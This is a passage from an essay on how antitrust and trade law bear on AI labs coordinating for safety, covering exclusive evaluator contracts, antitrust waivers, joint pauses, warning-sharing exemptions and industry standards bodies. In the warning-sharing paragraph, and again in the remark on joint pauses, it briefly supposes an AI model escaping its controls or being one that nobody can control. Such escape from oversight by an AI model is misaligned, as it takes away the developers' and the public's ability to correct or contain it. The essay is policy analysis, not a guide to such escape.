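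Suppose a law requires outside evaluations of frontier models, and one lab signs exclusive contracts with all the best evaluators and says this protects its secrets. If rivals can easily hire other good evaluators, the contracts fail the first step and are harmless. Otherwise, rivals' costs rise. In the earlier two-lab example, raising the rival's unit cost from 10 to 16 lifts the price from 40 to 42, so the contracts would also meet the second step, unless other labs were ready to supply customers at the old price.

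The two steps identify harm to competition but don't measure what the public gets in return. Even if the secrecy did prevent the theft of a dangerous model, someone would still have to decide how much that was worth. *Professional Engineers* suggests that an American court would be reluctant to make that judgment.

Trade law gives protective reasons more weight. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, lets governments restrict imports when necessary to protect life or health, among other reasons. But governments may not apply these restrictions in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries in the same position, or that amounts to a "disguised restriction on international trade".

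In the 1990s, the United States introduced rules to make petrol cleaner. It let most domestic refiners measure their progress from the quality of their own petrol in 1990, but held importers to a fixed standard that some found harder to meet. Venezuela and Brazil complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1996 its appeal judges accepted that clean air was a legitimate aim but ruled against the United States because of the unequal treatment. The judges didn't need to show that American officials had secretly wanted to protect domestic refiners, because a trade restriction can count as disguised based on how it works.

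The trade test binds only governments, but it is also useful for assessing what a company asks a government to do. In 2025, OpenAI suggested that friendly countries keep certain Chinese models out of their data centres on the grounds that the models violated privacy and created security risks. If those faults are the reason, the same rule should exclude any American model that has them. OpenAI could answer that the Chinese state's power over Chinese companies makes the cases different, and trade law has a separate exception for essential security interests.

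### Why Amodei asked for waivers

Labs that want to slow down together have a legal problem much like the engineers'. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei asked for antitrust waivers because the law might otherwise stop labs from coordinating. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the large labs "a cartel by any other name", according to The Indian Express. Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere competes with those labs, but the comparison is reasonable because a cartel also raises its members' profits by having them all produce less.

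Six months before Amodei's essay, Felstead (2026) pointed out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that if labs agree to stop developing a kind of model until they have dealt with a danger, a court could treat this as an agreement to restrict output, a standard example of what the Sherman Act forbids. The labs would have to argue that competition was making AI unsafe, which is close to the argument the engineers made and lost.

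Asking for an antitrust waiver is weak evidence of a plan to form a cartel. The Supreme Court told the engineers to take this kind of argument to Congress, which has exempted other industries before, including insurance and farm cooperatives. A secret agreement would be much more suspicious. The waiver's terms are better evidence than the request itself, because a lab that wanted only a safety pause wouldn't need permission to agree on prices or divide up customers.

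Sacks told the labs that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", without demanding regulation first. Each lab could lawfully decide this alone. But a binding agreement between them creates the legal risk, so his objection doesn't address Amodei's reason for wanting a waiver.

The day after Amodei's essay, Altman wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws to start building confidence in its safety. The two men disagree less than this suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic can each admit outside evaluators without an agreement between them, just as an engineer could decline on his own to quote a price. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was also its own decision. Amodei was right to expect more antitrust trouble with a joint limit on the pace of progress, and OpenAI's later proposal that labs agree on ceilings for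 their models would face the same problem.

Conditional promises fall somewhere between the two. If one lab announces that it will slow down when its rivals do, and they then slow down, someone might claim that this amounted to an agreement. American courts generally require more than similar behaviour to find an agreement. Still, a cautious lawyer might advise a lab to be vague about its conditions, which would make the promise much less useful for persuading rivals to be careful.

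### Lawful ways to cooperate

Felstead suggests several ways to reduce the risk without exempting AI labs from antitrust law altogether. One builds on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research projects under the rule of reason and limits what a losing company pays to the actual damage. On a loss like Indian Head's, that would mean $3.8 million instead of $11.4 million. Joint safety tests might already qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so a pause wouldn't.

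Congress could change that. Felstead would allow labs to restrict output if doing so demonstrably reduces a risk, as long as the process is open, temporary and subject to review. The exception could apply only after a specific trigger, such as the discovery of a dangerous ability. These limits would also make it harder to use safety as cover for an ordinary cartel, because the labs would have to name the danger and end the restrictions when it had passed.

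A 2015 law exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange warnings about cyberattacks for security purposes, and Felstead proposes similar protection for warnings about dangerous AI. A lab could then tell its competitors how a model had escaped its controls without first asking whether the conversation was legal. The companies could also use the same conversation to discuss release dates, so the protection should cover only the warnings.

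The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help without a new law by replacing the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. A lab can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for its view in advance. Felstead considers this more onerous, but if a lab kept blaming antitrust law for its failure to coordinate and never asked for such a review, outsiders would have reason to think that something else was stopping it.

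It is uncertain how far fear of antitrust law has held the labs back. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead thinks legal worries may explain the limit. A commercial explanation is at least as likely, since neither lab would want its closest competitor to study an unreleased product.

The four questions also apply to a joint pause. Recent incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face make the danger credible. It is less clear that a pause would help, because that depends on how the labs use the time and whether labs outside the agreement keep developing AI. A milder measure, such as sharing test results, might be enough for some dangers but not for a model that nobody can control.

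Equal treatment may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the labs agreed to delay selling their new models but kept using them for their own research. Customers and startups would have to wait, while the labs got further ahead of everyone who lacked such a model. The delay could still prevent misuse by criminals, but it would do little about the danger Amodei stressed, which comes from AI that speeds up AI development. A lab that gave that danger as its reason for the delay ought to restrict its own use too.

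Hassabis has proposed an industry-wide standards body that would develop tests for frontier models and work with federal agencies. The boiler and conduit cases are the best guide to what could go wrong with such a body. A lab's employee might help write a test that a competitor's model would be sure to fail, and customers might leave the competitor even if the result was unofficial. Barring people from ruling on their employers' rivals would reduce this risk.

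If the leading labs controlled the votes on a standard, *Allied Tube* suggests that they could face antitrust claims over its direct effect on the market, even if they sincerely believed the standard was necessary. A body of experts with no stake in any lab would be safer legally, but most of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that sell them.
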